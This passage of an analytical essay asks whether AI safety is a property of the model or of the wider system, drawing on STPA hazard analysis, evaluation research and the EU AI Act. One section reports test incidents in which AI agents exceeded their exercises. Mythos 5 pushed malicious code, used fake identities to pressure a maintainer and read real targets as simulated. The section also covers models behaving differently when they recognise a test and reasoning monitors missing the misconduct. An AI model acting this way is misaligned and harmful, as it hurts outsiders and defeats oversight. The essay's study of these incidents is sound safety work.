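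Because no physical material limits what software can do, developers keep adding functions and patches until nobody understands what the software should do. Leveson calls this the "curse of flexibility." Dobbe considers large generative models the extreme case and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. In many settings where mistakes can kill, Dobbe would prefer simpler models built for one job.

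Leveson's argument implies that nobody can certify a general-purpose model as safe before knowing what people will use it for. It doesn't imply that a safe general-purpose model is an oxymoron, because if only whole systems can be safe or unsafe, a model on its own is neither. To reach that stronger conclusion, Dobbe must also assume that these models are too complex for engineers to make safe in any serious use, and whether that is true is an empirical question.

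Penda's clinics in Nairobi are evidence against that premise, since a general-purpose model proved useful there after simpler software had fallen short. Penda got that result by testing the tool in its own clinics and changing how its staff worked with it. Dobbe recommends roughly this method, so the case supports the method more strongly than it supports the slogan.

### Misuse and the limits of a model's information

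Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar position in 2024, in *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main concern was misuse, and they compared making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They thought the assumption that safety is a property of the model was so common in AI that people rarely stated it. They also thought it lay behind companies' spending on attempts to provoke bad behaviour before release, proposals to restrict open models, and the search for an amount of training computation above which a model becomes dangerous.

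For example, an email asking staff to open an attachment by Friday is routine if the payroll office sends it, but part of a fraud if a thief does. The wording may be identical, so a model that drafts the email can't distinguish the two cases. Refusing all such requests would inconvenience thousands of payroll offices to obstruct a thief who can write the email without help. The email provider is better placed to stop the fraud because it can inspect the attachment.

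The argument is weaker for requests with few innocent uses. A detailed plan for spreading a disease is dangerous whoever reads it, so a model can refuse to provide one without knowing who is asking.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or the setting, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. This is sound advice about where to act, but Leveson's argument is about what can be called safe. Just as a new lock can make a house more secure without being secure apart from the house, changing a model can make a system safer even if the model can't be called safe on its own.

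### What stays the same when a model moves

The case for judging models themselves rests on the properties that stay the same when someone copies a model to another computer. A model that can find weaknesses in software has that ability whether a bank or a criminal is using it. Similarly, fire regulations sensibly classify petrol as flammable wherever it is stored, even though whether it burns down a warehouse depends on the sprinklers.

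The point is strongest when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set by training. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for abuse and suspend accounts. Once it has published the weights, anyone can run a copy without those safeguards, and the company can't recall it. The copy keeps only the protections built into the weights.

Developers can try to make a model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, assessed this method for published models that work with proteins. It found the method effective and selective, but not necessarily durable if someone trains the model further. A safeguard inside the model can therefore fail after the developer has released the weights. Misusing such a model would also require materials and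 a laboratory, so safety still depends partly on the model's surroundings, which the developer no longer controls.

Models also differ in what they tend to do. Anthropic (2026) reported simulations in which models from six developers engaged in misconduct as autonomous agents. It also described a real case in which an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. If several organisations deploy an agent that tends to act like this, each will have to deal with the same tendency.

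Autonomy strengthens the argument that safety belongs to the model. A nurse can ignore a mistaken alarm, but an agent that writes and runs its own commands may complete a harmful action before anyone reads about it. Fewer people can catch the model's errors before they cause harm, so safety depends more on the model itself.

A model that behaves better can still pose more risk. In a risk assessment of its model Mythos Preview, Anthropic said the model appeared to be the best-aligned it had released, meaning the one that most reliably acted as intended. But it was also far more capable than earlier models, and people gave it more autonomy, so it could do more damage when it misbehaved. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the assessment's conclusion that the risk of serious harm from misaligned actions was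 "very low, but higher than for previous models".

### The tests that reached real people

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing AI agents on a cybersecurity exercise that required them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took actions on the real internet that went beyond the exercise. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

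Much of the explanation for the agents' misconduct lies outside the model. AISI had given the agents internet access to see what they could do under realistic conditions, and had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous activity. Some of the instructions wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, because that hadn't seemed necessary. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. The misconduct began on 25 July, and general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff then stopped everything within about an hour.

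None of this fully explains why one model behaved so much worse than the others. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. This wasn't a controlled comparison, since only some runs had the faulty instructions. But UK AISI reports that agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that when faulty instructions put the intended route off limits, Mythos 5 tried to use it anyway in seven runs out of ten.

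Anthropic (2026) reported four similar incidents in September, involving four different models, in exercises that an outside partner had built. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a faulty configuration had left them connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. One of the four incidents happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

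Anthropic changed its mind about what caused the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling the real internet a simulation in their written reasoning. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way that justified carrying on. It still says none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been offline.

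Both explanations can be correct, because removing either cause would have prevented the harm. An isolated network would have stopped Mythos 5 from reaching anyone. A model that gave up when it recognised a real target would also have prevented the harm. An internal Anthropic research model did give up in one of the four incidents, but that may have been luck, since it went on attacking in most reruns.

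Released products include the filters that AISI and Anthropic had switched off, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often ordinary customers would see such conduct. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases elsewhere, in which Claude models worked around access restrictions and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic rated these cases as much less severe, with minimal effects.

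### Replaying the incident with other models

Experiments can separate the effects of the model from those of the setting by varying one while keeping the other fixed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) varied both in this way for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, using simulated services so that no model could affect the real internet.

The researchers wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent was stuck on a cybersecurity exercise and could attack someone unconnected with it. They measured how often each of eight models attempted the final harmful step. When a model stopped short of that step, they checked its written reasoning for the main stated reason.

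| Model | Attempted the final harmful step | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
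| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The network, the instructions and the absence of filters were the same for every model, so the spread from 0% to 60% must come from differences between the models. This is the best evidence in the episode that the model mattered. Anthropic's three later models did far better than Mythos 5, but OpenAI's newer model did worse than its predecessors, so models don't always improve with each release.

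Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have zeros, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because the attack was outside its task or harmful. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might have gone further if the attack had been easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because most of its runs hit a length limit before they finished.

Changing the setting also had a large effect. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted Mythos 5 partway through the original incident and edited the summary of its work so far. When they added 16 statements indicating that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise, the model continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25. They rightly find those three runs worrying, but an instruction that anyone could have written beforehand reduced the rate from 100% to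 12%, at least in this simulation.

In Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In AISI's scenarios, the two newer models had reached the final step in 1% of runs or fewer. The two teams used different scenarios and counted different actions, so neither result refutes the other, but nobody can quote a single rate at which Mythos 5.1 misbehaves. Both teams found that Mythos 5 behaved worst, and that finding is more dependable than the rates.

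According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped the newer Claude models improve. Anthropic's September report offers some evidence for this, as adding more exercises in good conduct to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Järviniemi and colleagues are more cautious about the cause. The newer Claude models noted in their reasoning that their conduct might be being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test might behave differently in real use.

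GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite difficulty, because in 89% of runs it correctly wrote in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated. It may have attacked because nothing in the simulation was real, in which case the 32% figure overstates the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to take such conduct seriously, because Mythos 5 had also called real people simulated.

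If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its score depends partly on how recognisable the test is. Comparing models in identical scenarios doesn't remove this problem, because one model may recognise a test that another mistakes for real use. The replays show that the models behave differently, but not yet whether the newer ones have better dispositions or are better at recognising tests.

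### What tests of each kind can establish

A test of a model can prove that something is possible. After July 2026, nobody can reasonably doubt that an AI agent may try to deceive a stranger in order to finish a task, without anyone telling it to. It is much harder to prove that a model won't do something. Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs, but suppose a model would make one in every 1,000 runs of this kind. If the runs were independent, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be

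0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 74%

Such a model would probably pass the test, and over a million similar tasks it would make about 1,000 attempts.

More runs would help with that problem, but not with situations that no tester has thought of. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misconduct this severe. It had never run a test that both gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no permitted solution.

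A model's answers to direct questions do not reliably show how it will act. Järviniemi and colleagues asked seven models directly about the attack from the original incident. Six of them often continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that it would harm real people.

Examining a model's surroundings can sometimes support a claim about every model at once. If a test network has no connection to the internet, an agent can't use it to reach an outsider, whatever the agent is disposed to do. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. But a more capable model might find a way out of an environment that contained an older one, and many products would be useless offline. An agent that books travel has to deal with real airlines, so its developer has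 to rely more on filters, monitoring and how the model itself behaves.

Some of those safeguards depend on the model they are supposed to control. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have missed Mythos 5's incident at Anthropic, because the monitor concluded from the reasoning that the setting was simulated and nobody was being hurt. Leveson's argument predicts this sort of interaction, and testing the monitor with a more candid model might not have revealed it. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen did reliably catch such conduct, and the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents it studied closely.

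An assessment of the wider system goes out of date when someone changes the model. UK AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. The judgement may have been correct at first and become outdated without any change to the network or staff.

How much an assessor can rely on evidence about the model or about the whole system depends on who controls the rest of the system. A developer that is about to publish a model's weights won't know who will run it or with what safeguards, so it has to judge the model's safety mainly by what the model can do and how easily someone could undo its training. A hospital that rents access to the same model has much more to examine, including its own alarms, staff and procedures. It also needs to know when the supplier replaces the model,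 because its earlier test results may no longer apply.

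## How assessors decide what to include

Nobody can examine everything that affects a patient's safety, so anyone who assesses the hospital alarm has to choose what to look at. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes a common mistake in making this choice, the framing trap, which is failing to model the whole system over which a social goal, such as fairness, has to hold. The paper is about research on fair machine learning, where almost every study considered only a model with its inputs and outputs.

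Their example is software that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date if a judge releases her before trial. They describe three frames an evaluator can apply to it.

| Frame | What the evaluator examines | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | How well the outputs match the labels in the data | Does the model predict missed court dates in new cases? |
| Data | The choice of inputs and labels as well | Do defendants of different races get similar scores? |
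| Sociotechnical | The judge and the court as well | Do they get similar decisions? |

Suppose the software recommends detaining 30% of defendants in each of two groups. The judge follows every recommendation for the first group but releases half of the people flagged in the second. She detains 30% of one group and 15% of the other, although the software recommended the same rate for both. Selbst and colleagues point out that real judges don't follow such scores consistently, so a guarantee of fairness that leaves out the judge may not hold once a judge uses the scores. Testing the software alone is still useful, because without that test nobody could tell whether the gap came from the scores or from the judge.

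### Hazard analysis of the hospital alarm

An assessor who knows that the analysis should include people still has to decide which people, and what to ask about them. Safety engineers have a procedure for this called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains in four steps. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) describes safety as a control problem. A person, a program or an organisation acts on something, learns from feedback what happened, and acts again. Inadequate control can lead to a loss.

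The first step is to name the losses, which are things of value that the people with a stake in the system refuse to lose. For the hospital these might be:

- L1: A patient dies or suffers lasting harm.
- L2: A member of staff suffers lasting harm.

Neither mentions the software or the nurses, because a loss that names a cause narrows the search before it has begun. The analyst then derives the hazards that could lead to these losses:

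- H1: An ill patient goes more than 30 minutes without an examination (L1).
- H2: Other urgent patients on the ward have no nurse free to help them (L1, L2).
- H3: A well patient receives treatment for the illness (L1).

The hospital and its 30-minute limit are both invented. A 40-minute wait is a hazard even if the patient recovers, because another patient might not. Leveson and Thomas advise against using the word "unsafe" when describing a hazard, because it leaves unclear exactly what has to be prevented. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint, such as "a clinician must examine every ill patient within 30 minutes". The analyst can add a second constraint for when the first is broken, such as "if 30 minutes pass, someone must notice and send help".

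In the second step, the analyst draws who controls what and what feedback comes back.

| Controller | Actions | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Set the threshold and the number of nurses | Monthly number of alarms, but not how quickly nurses answered |
| Nurses | Examine patients and call doctors | Patients' condition and test results |
| Software | Sounds the alarm or stays silent | Pulse, temperature and blood results, but not whether anyone came |
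| Supplier | Updates the model | Complaints about false alarms, but no list of missed patients |

Drawing this can reveal a fault before any further analysis. Here, the managers decide how many nurses to employ without seeing how long patients wait, and the supplier hears about only one of the model's two kinds of error. An alarm has no authority over a nurse, so on a strict reading of the handbook it is feedback to her rather than a control action. Leveson and Thomas say that confusing the two rarely affects the results, because the last step looks for missing and late feedback anyway.

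In the third step, assessors identify how each action could cause a hazard. There are four ways: the controller doesn't take the action, takes it when it shouldn't, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.

| Action | Not taken | Taken when it shouldn't be | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software sounds the alarm | It stays silent about an ill patient | It sounds for a well patient while every nurse has an urgent case | It sounds too late for treatment to work | It stops before anyone has answered |
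| Nurse examines the patient | She doesn't go to an ill patient | She goes to a well patient while someone else needs her more | She arrives after 30 minutes | She leaves before she has ruled out the illness |
| Managers assign staff to answer alarms | They assign nobody at night | They assign the only nurse watching the sickest patients | They add staff a month after lowering the threshold | They withdraw the extra staff while false alarms are still frequent |

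Every entry needs a context, because whether sounding an alarm is safe depends on the situation. The handbook says the four categories are provably complete, but this applies only to the column headings. An analyst who has never worked a night shift may still overlook the nurse watching the sickest patients.

Finally, the analyst works backwards to the causes, each of which leads to a requirement. A nurse may fail to go to an ill patient because about seven in ten alarms are false and she believes this is another one. She may have been instructed to finish giving out medicines first, or her pager may not work near the lifts. She may do everything right but call a doctor whose shift has ended. The software may fail to raise an alarm because the laboratory was slow and it is still using yesterday's blood results.

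| Who must act | Requirement | Cause it deals with |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Make the software treat old blood results as missing and tell the nurse | The software uses yesterday's results |
| Supplier | Make the alarm call a second nurse if nobody responds in five minutes | The first nurse is busy or her pager doesn't work |
| Ward | Give one nurse on each shift only duties that she can interrupt | The nurse has to finish giving out medicines |
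| Ward | Confirm at each handover which doctor is on call | The nurse calls someone who has gone home |
| Managers | Count the alarms a new threshold would cause before switching it on | Extra staff arrive too late |
| Managers | Review a sample of patients for whom no alarm sounded | Nobody learns about missed cases |

Testing the model on stored records would have found at most one of these causes, the old blood results, and only if the records included each result's arrival time. The requirements can also create new problems. Calling a second nurse could leave other urgent patients without one (hazard H2), so the analyst has to ask the same four questions about that action.

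### Where to stop

The alarm's surroundings have no obvious end, so an analyst could keep adding controllers indefinitely. Leveson and Thomas would include the parts that the system's designers have some control over. Engineers at a nuclear power plant can control the release of radioactive material but not the wind, so only the release falls within the system boundary. By the same rule, the hospital would include its rota but not the national shortage of nurses. It would still have to plan for conditions it can't control, such as that shortage or a flu outbreak.

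The rule gives different answers depending on whose control counts. The alarm's supplier can change the software but not the rota, so an analysis by the supplier alone would leave out the nurses. Leveson and Thomas describe a case from Washington state in which a car rental company fitted its cars with a device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device disabled cars while ferries were carrying them, and the cars blocked the ferries until tow trucks could remove them. The device had worked as designed, but neither the ferry operator nor the rental company controlled both the device and the ferry. The rule therefore works better if it includes everything the organisations involved could change together.

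An analyst also has to decide how much detail to include. Leveson and Thomas first treat a whole flight crew as one controller and split it up only when necessary for the analysis. The hospital could likewise treat "the nurses" as one controller until it finds a hazard that depends on the difference between day and night shifts.

Selbst and colleagues recommend including at least one technical and one social element, though they accept that including everyone and everything would remove the benefits of simplifying. They also want evaluators to state which parts they examined, so that nobody mistakes a guarantee about the scores for a guarantee about the court. An assessor could easily meet this minimum and still do a poor assessment, for example by including the nurses' training manual but not observing any nurses.

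### People who control nothing

Critical scholars can object that a boundary based on control reflects who already has power. Selbst and colleagues note that people subject to a technology often have "little voice at all" in deciding what counts as fair, while researchers tend to listen to groups they already know. According to the handbook, management, regulations or customers may define which losses to consider. Australian welfare claimants were none of these, so if the department had analysed Robodebt, it could have listed overpayments as a loss and left out false debts.

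Leveson and Thomas offer a partial answer. They include any loss that is unacceptable to any stakeholder, even if the designers can't control it, so harm to the claimant can count even if she controls nothing. But someone has to ask her which losses she finds unacceptable, and *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) finds that current AI evaluation offers few shared ways for affected communities to shape what evaluators measure.

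Selbst and colleagues raise a related problem, which they call the solutionism trap. Someone who starts with the technology and works outwards never gets the chance to ask whether anyone should build it. Every table above starts from the assumption that the hospital will have an alarm. Having more nurses make regular checks might help more patients for the same money, and the assessor needs to compare the two options before working out how to make the alarm safer.

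The handbook also tells analysts to document their assumptions and any losses they have excluded. *Measuring the Machine* similarly recommends that evaluators testing generative AI write down their worldview, the proxies they rely on and what they can't observe. For the alarm, such a record might look like this.

| Left out | Assumption | Who suffers if it is wrong | What should reopen the question |
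|---|---|---|---|
| Two smaller wards | Nurses there respond as quickly as on the main ward | Patients on those wards | Slower responses for a month |
| Patients' relatives | Nurses already act on what relatives tell them | Patients who can't speak for themselves | A complaint that nobody listened |
| The people who labelled the training data | Their working conditions don't affect detection | The labellers, and patients with unusual symptoms | Evidence of rushed or disputed labels |

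A record like this gives outsiders something specific to dispute. A patients' group that can't redo the analysis can still report that nurses on the smaller wards take twice as long. The record should therefore be public, or at least available to the people named in its third column.

Recording exclusions only partly answers the objection. Analysts can't record an exclusion they haven't noticed, and people may not act on a written warning, as happened with the early legal advice against Robodebt's income averaging. People outside the boundary also depend on those inside it to reconsider where it was drawn.

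### Capability, human interaction and systemic impact

STPA starts from one system, but a company that releases a chatbot for millions of uses can't draw a control structure for each one. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) instead sorts evaluations into three levels by how much of the system's surroundings they take into account.

Capability evaluations examine the software and its technical parts, including its outputs and training data. Human interaction evaluations examine what happens when people use it, including whether it works for them and whether they trust it too much. Systemic impact evaluations examine its effects on a larger system, such as an economy, an institution or the natural environment. For misinformation, the first kind might measure how often a model states falsehoods, the second whether readers believe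 them, and the third whether public trust in the news falls. An evaluator can do the three in any order or all at once.

In the same paper, Weidinger and colleagues define an AI system as a model, possibly with filters, that is ready to go into a product. They also call AI systems sociotechnical because the technology needs both people and machines to work. Like NIST's framework, theirs combines a software definition with a broad assessment.

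The researchers collected the safety evaluations they knew had been applied to generative AI by 10 October 2023. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) reports the share of these evaluations at each level.

| Level | Share of evaluations, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Capability | 85.6% |
| Human interaction | 9.1% |
| Systemic impact | 5.3% |

Coverage was also narrow within the first level. About three quarters of all evaluations tested text, four tested audio, and none tested video. Of 83 evaluations of how AI represents groups of people, 17% were about the link between occupations and two genders.

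The first collection depended on what the researchers and their reviewers happened to know. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) searched more systematically for *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, covering more than 200 evaluations up to December 2023, and found the same lack of context. They attribute it partly to habit, since AI developers know and like automated benchmarks, and partly to limited access, since outsiders can often query a commercial model but can't inspect its filters or training data.

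The percentages give every evaluation equal weight. A researcher can publish ten automated tests in the time it takes to run one field study, and that study may be more informative than all ten. Both reviews also left out work on other kinds of AI, such as studies of hospital risk scores. The reviews are good evidence that few people had examined how the public used generative AI, but they don't show what share of evaluations should examine it.

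Weidinger and Isaac also suggest that developers should have the main responsibility for evaluating capability, companies that build applications for evaluating human interaction, and governments and other outsiders for evaluating systemic impact, though no group would be solely responsible for any level. This division matches what each group can observe. It is also convenient for a developer like Google DeepMind, where the researchers worked, because it leaves the most expensive and contentious studies mainly to others.

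### Evaluation since 2023

Recent work describes much the same gap. According to *Safe for Whom?* (2025), most safety evaluations still test isolated prompts and responses without considering who is using the model and why. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) adds that when evaluations do involve people, they usually have them judge the output. Google, for example, asked experts whether its Gemini models had correctly answered 50 questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This doesn't measure how much more a person could do with the answers.

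*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports developers published when releasing models, along with 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. It covered seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the treatment of data workers. Developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and those on bias and environmental impact were becoming rarer. Outsiders covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but only developers could say with authority where their data came from or what conditions their content moderators worked in. In interviews, developers said they gave such disclosures low priority unless the disclosures helped sell the product or comply with a rule.

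Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out evaluations of effects on people and society. Their findings therefore concern gaps in what developers disclose about a model and can't show whether the two outer levels have grown. None of these works repeats the 2023 count, so the current shares are unclear. Large studies of people using AI now exist, such as the trials with Fitbit users and in Nairobi clinics.

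Researchers largely agree that such studies should be done, but increasingly argue about how to do them. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) uses 28 case studies to argue that evaluators should track how people's outcomes change over time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out how to compare people who have access to an AI system with people who don't, whether the trial is testing a model or something broader. Even a good study can miss faults if it is done before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use.

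### Audits that test the users too

An ordinary algorithm audit sends a program varied inputs and compares the outputs. In *Sociotechnical Audits*, Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023) also vary what people see and measure how they respond. They tried this on online advertising with 244 paid volunteers who installed a browser tool. In the first week, the tool recorded the adverts each person received. In the second week, the researchers paired participants at random and swapped their adverts, so each saw adverts targeted at the other.

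People responded better to the adverts aimed at them. But within a week they had begun to get used to the other person's adverts, which suggests that some of targeting's apparent success comes from repeated exposure. An audit of the advertising software alone could have shown who received which advert, but not that people's responses were changing.

Two weeks is too short to show where those responses would have settled, and people who agree to install a tracking tool may not be typical. The method is also harder to use where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital can't withhold real alarms to see what nurses do, but it could add simulated alarms on some shifts and measure whether nurses respond more slowly to all alarms.

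### Adding people to the risk formula

STPA considers the worst case and doesn't estimate probabilities, so it can't tell a hospital with a limited budget which requirement to meet first. Engineers usually rank dangers with a definition of risk that Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick published in 1981. It is a list of triplets:

Risk = {(scenario, likelihood, consequence)} for every scenario

Ill patients get help too late in two main scenarios. For every 1,000 patients, the alarm software misses ten who are ill, and nurses respond too late to another 16 for whom the alarm sounded. If the consequences are equally bad in both scenarios, the hospital should look first at the nurses' response.

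Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, argue that this formula makes it easy to overlook how well people, technology and organisation fit together. They add a variable called socio-technical alignment (STA):

Risk = STA × {(scenario, likelihood, consequence)}

STA can take any value above 0 and up to 2. A value of 1 leaves the risk unchanged, a lower value reduces it and a higher one increases it. STA depends on three other quantities: how transparent the technology is, how competent and appropriately trusting its operators are, and how good the organisation's training and safety culture are. A weakness in any of these raises STA.

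They illustrate this with a system for fuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI system predicts whether escaping hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, which gives operators time to act before an automatic shutdown. Engineers then add one component that monitors the AI and another that checks its input data. Without new training and procedures, these additions could increase the risk, because they complicate the operators' job, and operators may not know which output to trust if the monitor contradicts the AI. Assessors using conventional methods would typically count fewer missed warnings and conclude that the risk had fallen.

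This is a good reason to look at the operators again after every technical change, but nobody can yet measure STA. Flehmig and colleagues don't say how to calculate it from its three parts or how to weight them. They haven't chosen proxies for qualities such as safety culture, and they acknowledge that their example includes too little testing to validate the variable.

The formula also has a problem that better data wouldn't solve. They write that "×" stands for interaction, which leaves open whether STA changes the likelihood, the consequence or both. If it means multiplying the likelihoods, an STA of 0.5 would halve the number of ill patients who get help too late, from 26 to 13. But training the nurses better can help only the 16 patients whose alarms they answered too late. Halving that number would leave 18 patients without timely help, because the software would still miss ten.

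The hospital would do better to measure the nurses' response rate directly and use it to estimate the likelihood of the relevant scenario. Flehmig and colleagues concede that the standard formula can include social factors in this way, but worry that assessors will forget them. Their variable is therefore useful as a reminder on a form, but not for calculations.

### What a wider assessment costs

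A wide assessment takes more time. If the hospital's control structure has ten actions, the four questions produce 40 combinations, each of which may have several contexts and causes. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA takes much less time and money than older methods of hazard analysis. This helps an airline that already does hazard analysis, but a software company that has only run benchmarks would still have extra work.

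The assessor also needs access to more organisations. She has to get response times from the hospital and information about the training data from the supplier, and either may refuse. Even if both agree, each may want its information kept from the other, so she has to work out what she can tell the supplier about the hospital's mistakes.

The handbook describes a system as "an abstraction conceived by the analyst", so two competent teams can also draw different boundaries and find different hazards. Narrow tests have weaknesses too. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* cites a review of 445 benchmarks, only 16% of which included any statistical testing. But benchmarks are easier to repeat than three months of observation on a ward, which a second team can't reproduce exactly.

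If the hospital can afford two independent teams, it can compare their lists to estimate how many harms both missed. Suppose one team finds 30 ways in which the alarm could lead to harm, the other finds 40, and 24 are on both lists. If the teams found them independently and all were equally easy to find, the total would be about 50 (30 × 40 ÷ 24). Together the teams have found 46, so they would have missed roughly four. The true number missed is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

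The most serious weakness is the lack of evidence that wide assessments prevent more harm. Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods did and many more. In some comparisons, the system had already had an accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only those using STPA found its cause. That is better evidence than a longer list of possible causes, but the claim comes from the people who developed and teach the method. The claim is also only about finding causes, which a hospital may then fail to fix.

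A direct test would randomly assign some hospitals to a wide assessment and others to a test of the software alone, then count the patients who came to harm. Suppose one patient in 1,000 suffers serious harm and a wide assessment halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the trial would need about 47,000 patients in each group. It would need more because patients in the same hospital share its staff and procedures. Researchers could run a smaller trial by measuring how often nurses answer alarms in time, but they would have to assume that faster answers lead to fewer deaths.

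## Legal duties and responsibility under a software definition

An assessor can redraw a system's boundary when new evidence comes in, but a legislature has less freedom to do so because companies need to know in advance which rules apply to them. Legislation can still regulate much more than the system it defines. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system, but it also gives organisations duties concerning their data, staff and procedures.

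### What the AI Act requires around the software

The Act separates providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. In the invented hospital, the alarm's supplier is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the EU's July 2026 amendments did not change any of these three definitions.

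The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because the Act lists their use, for example in recruitment, credit scoring or decisions on welfare benefits. Others are high-risk because they affect the safety of a product that needs outside approval, such as many medical devices.

| Duty | Who holds it | What it covers besides the software |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance (Article 10) | Provider | Where data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, what they are supposed to measure |
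| Human oversight (Article 14) | Provider | Whether the people in charge can understand the system, override it and stop it |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Provider | Written procedures for testing, data and incidents, and the responsibilities of managers and staff |
| Proper use (Article 26) | Deployer | Who supervises the system, how the deployer monitors it, and whom the deployer informs |
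| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies and some private deployers | Who might suffer harm, how, and where they can complain |

Article 10 covers much of what researchers in critical data studies look for. Providers have to state their assumptions about what the data measure, which would have obliged the makers of the American health software to defend using cost as a measure of illness. Providers must also look for bias where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as happens when police patrols produce the records used to direct the next patrols.

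Finding that kind of bias often requires sensitive information. Showing that the health software passed over sicker Black patients, for example, required knowing the patients' race. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended this permission to deployers and to providers of other systems, if no other data would serve and they delete the sensitive data afterwards. The new rule doesn't require these checks, so a hospital can still choose not to check its alarm for bias.

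The Act splits human oversight between the two organisations. The provider has to design the system so that people can supervise it and stay aware of automation bias. The deployer has to choose people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. But Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources, and it doesn't set a number of nurses or a limit on how long a patient may wait. A hospital with one well-trained nurse for three wards could claim that it complies, and a regulator would have to argue that she lacked the necessary support.

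The European Commission's *Article 26*, an official summary, lists further duties for deployers. They must monitor the system, manage its input data, keep logs for at least six months, and report risks and incidents to the provider and the authorities. In the invented hospital, the supplier heard about false alarms but not about missed patients. These duties would help with that fault only if somebody at the hospital noticed the missed patients.

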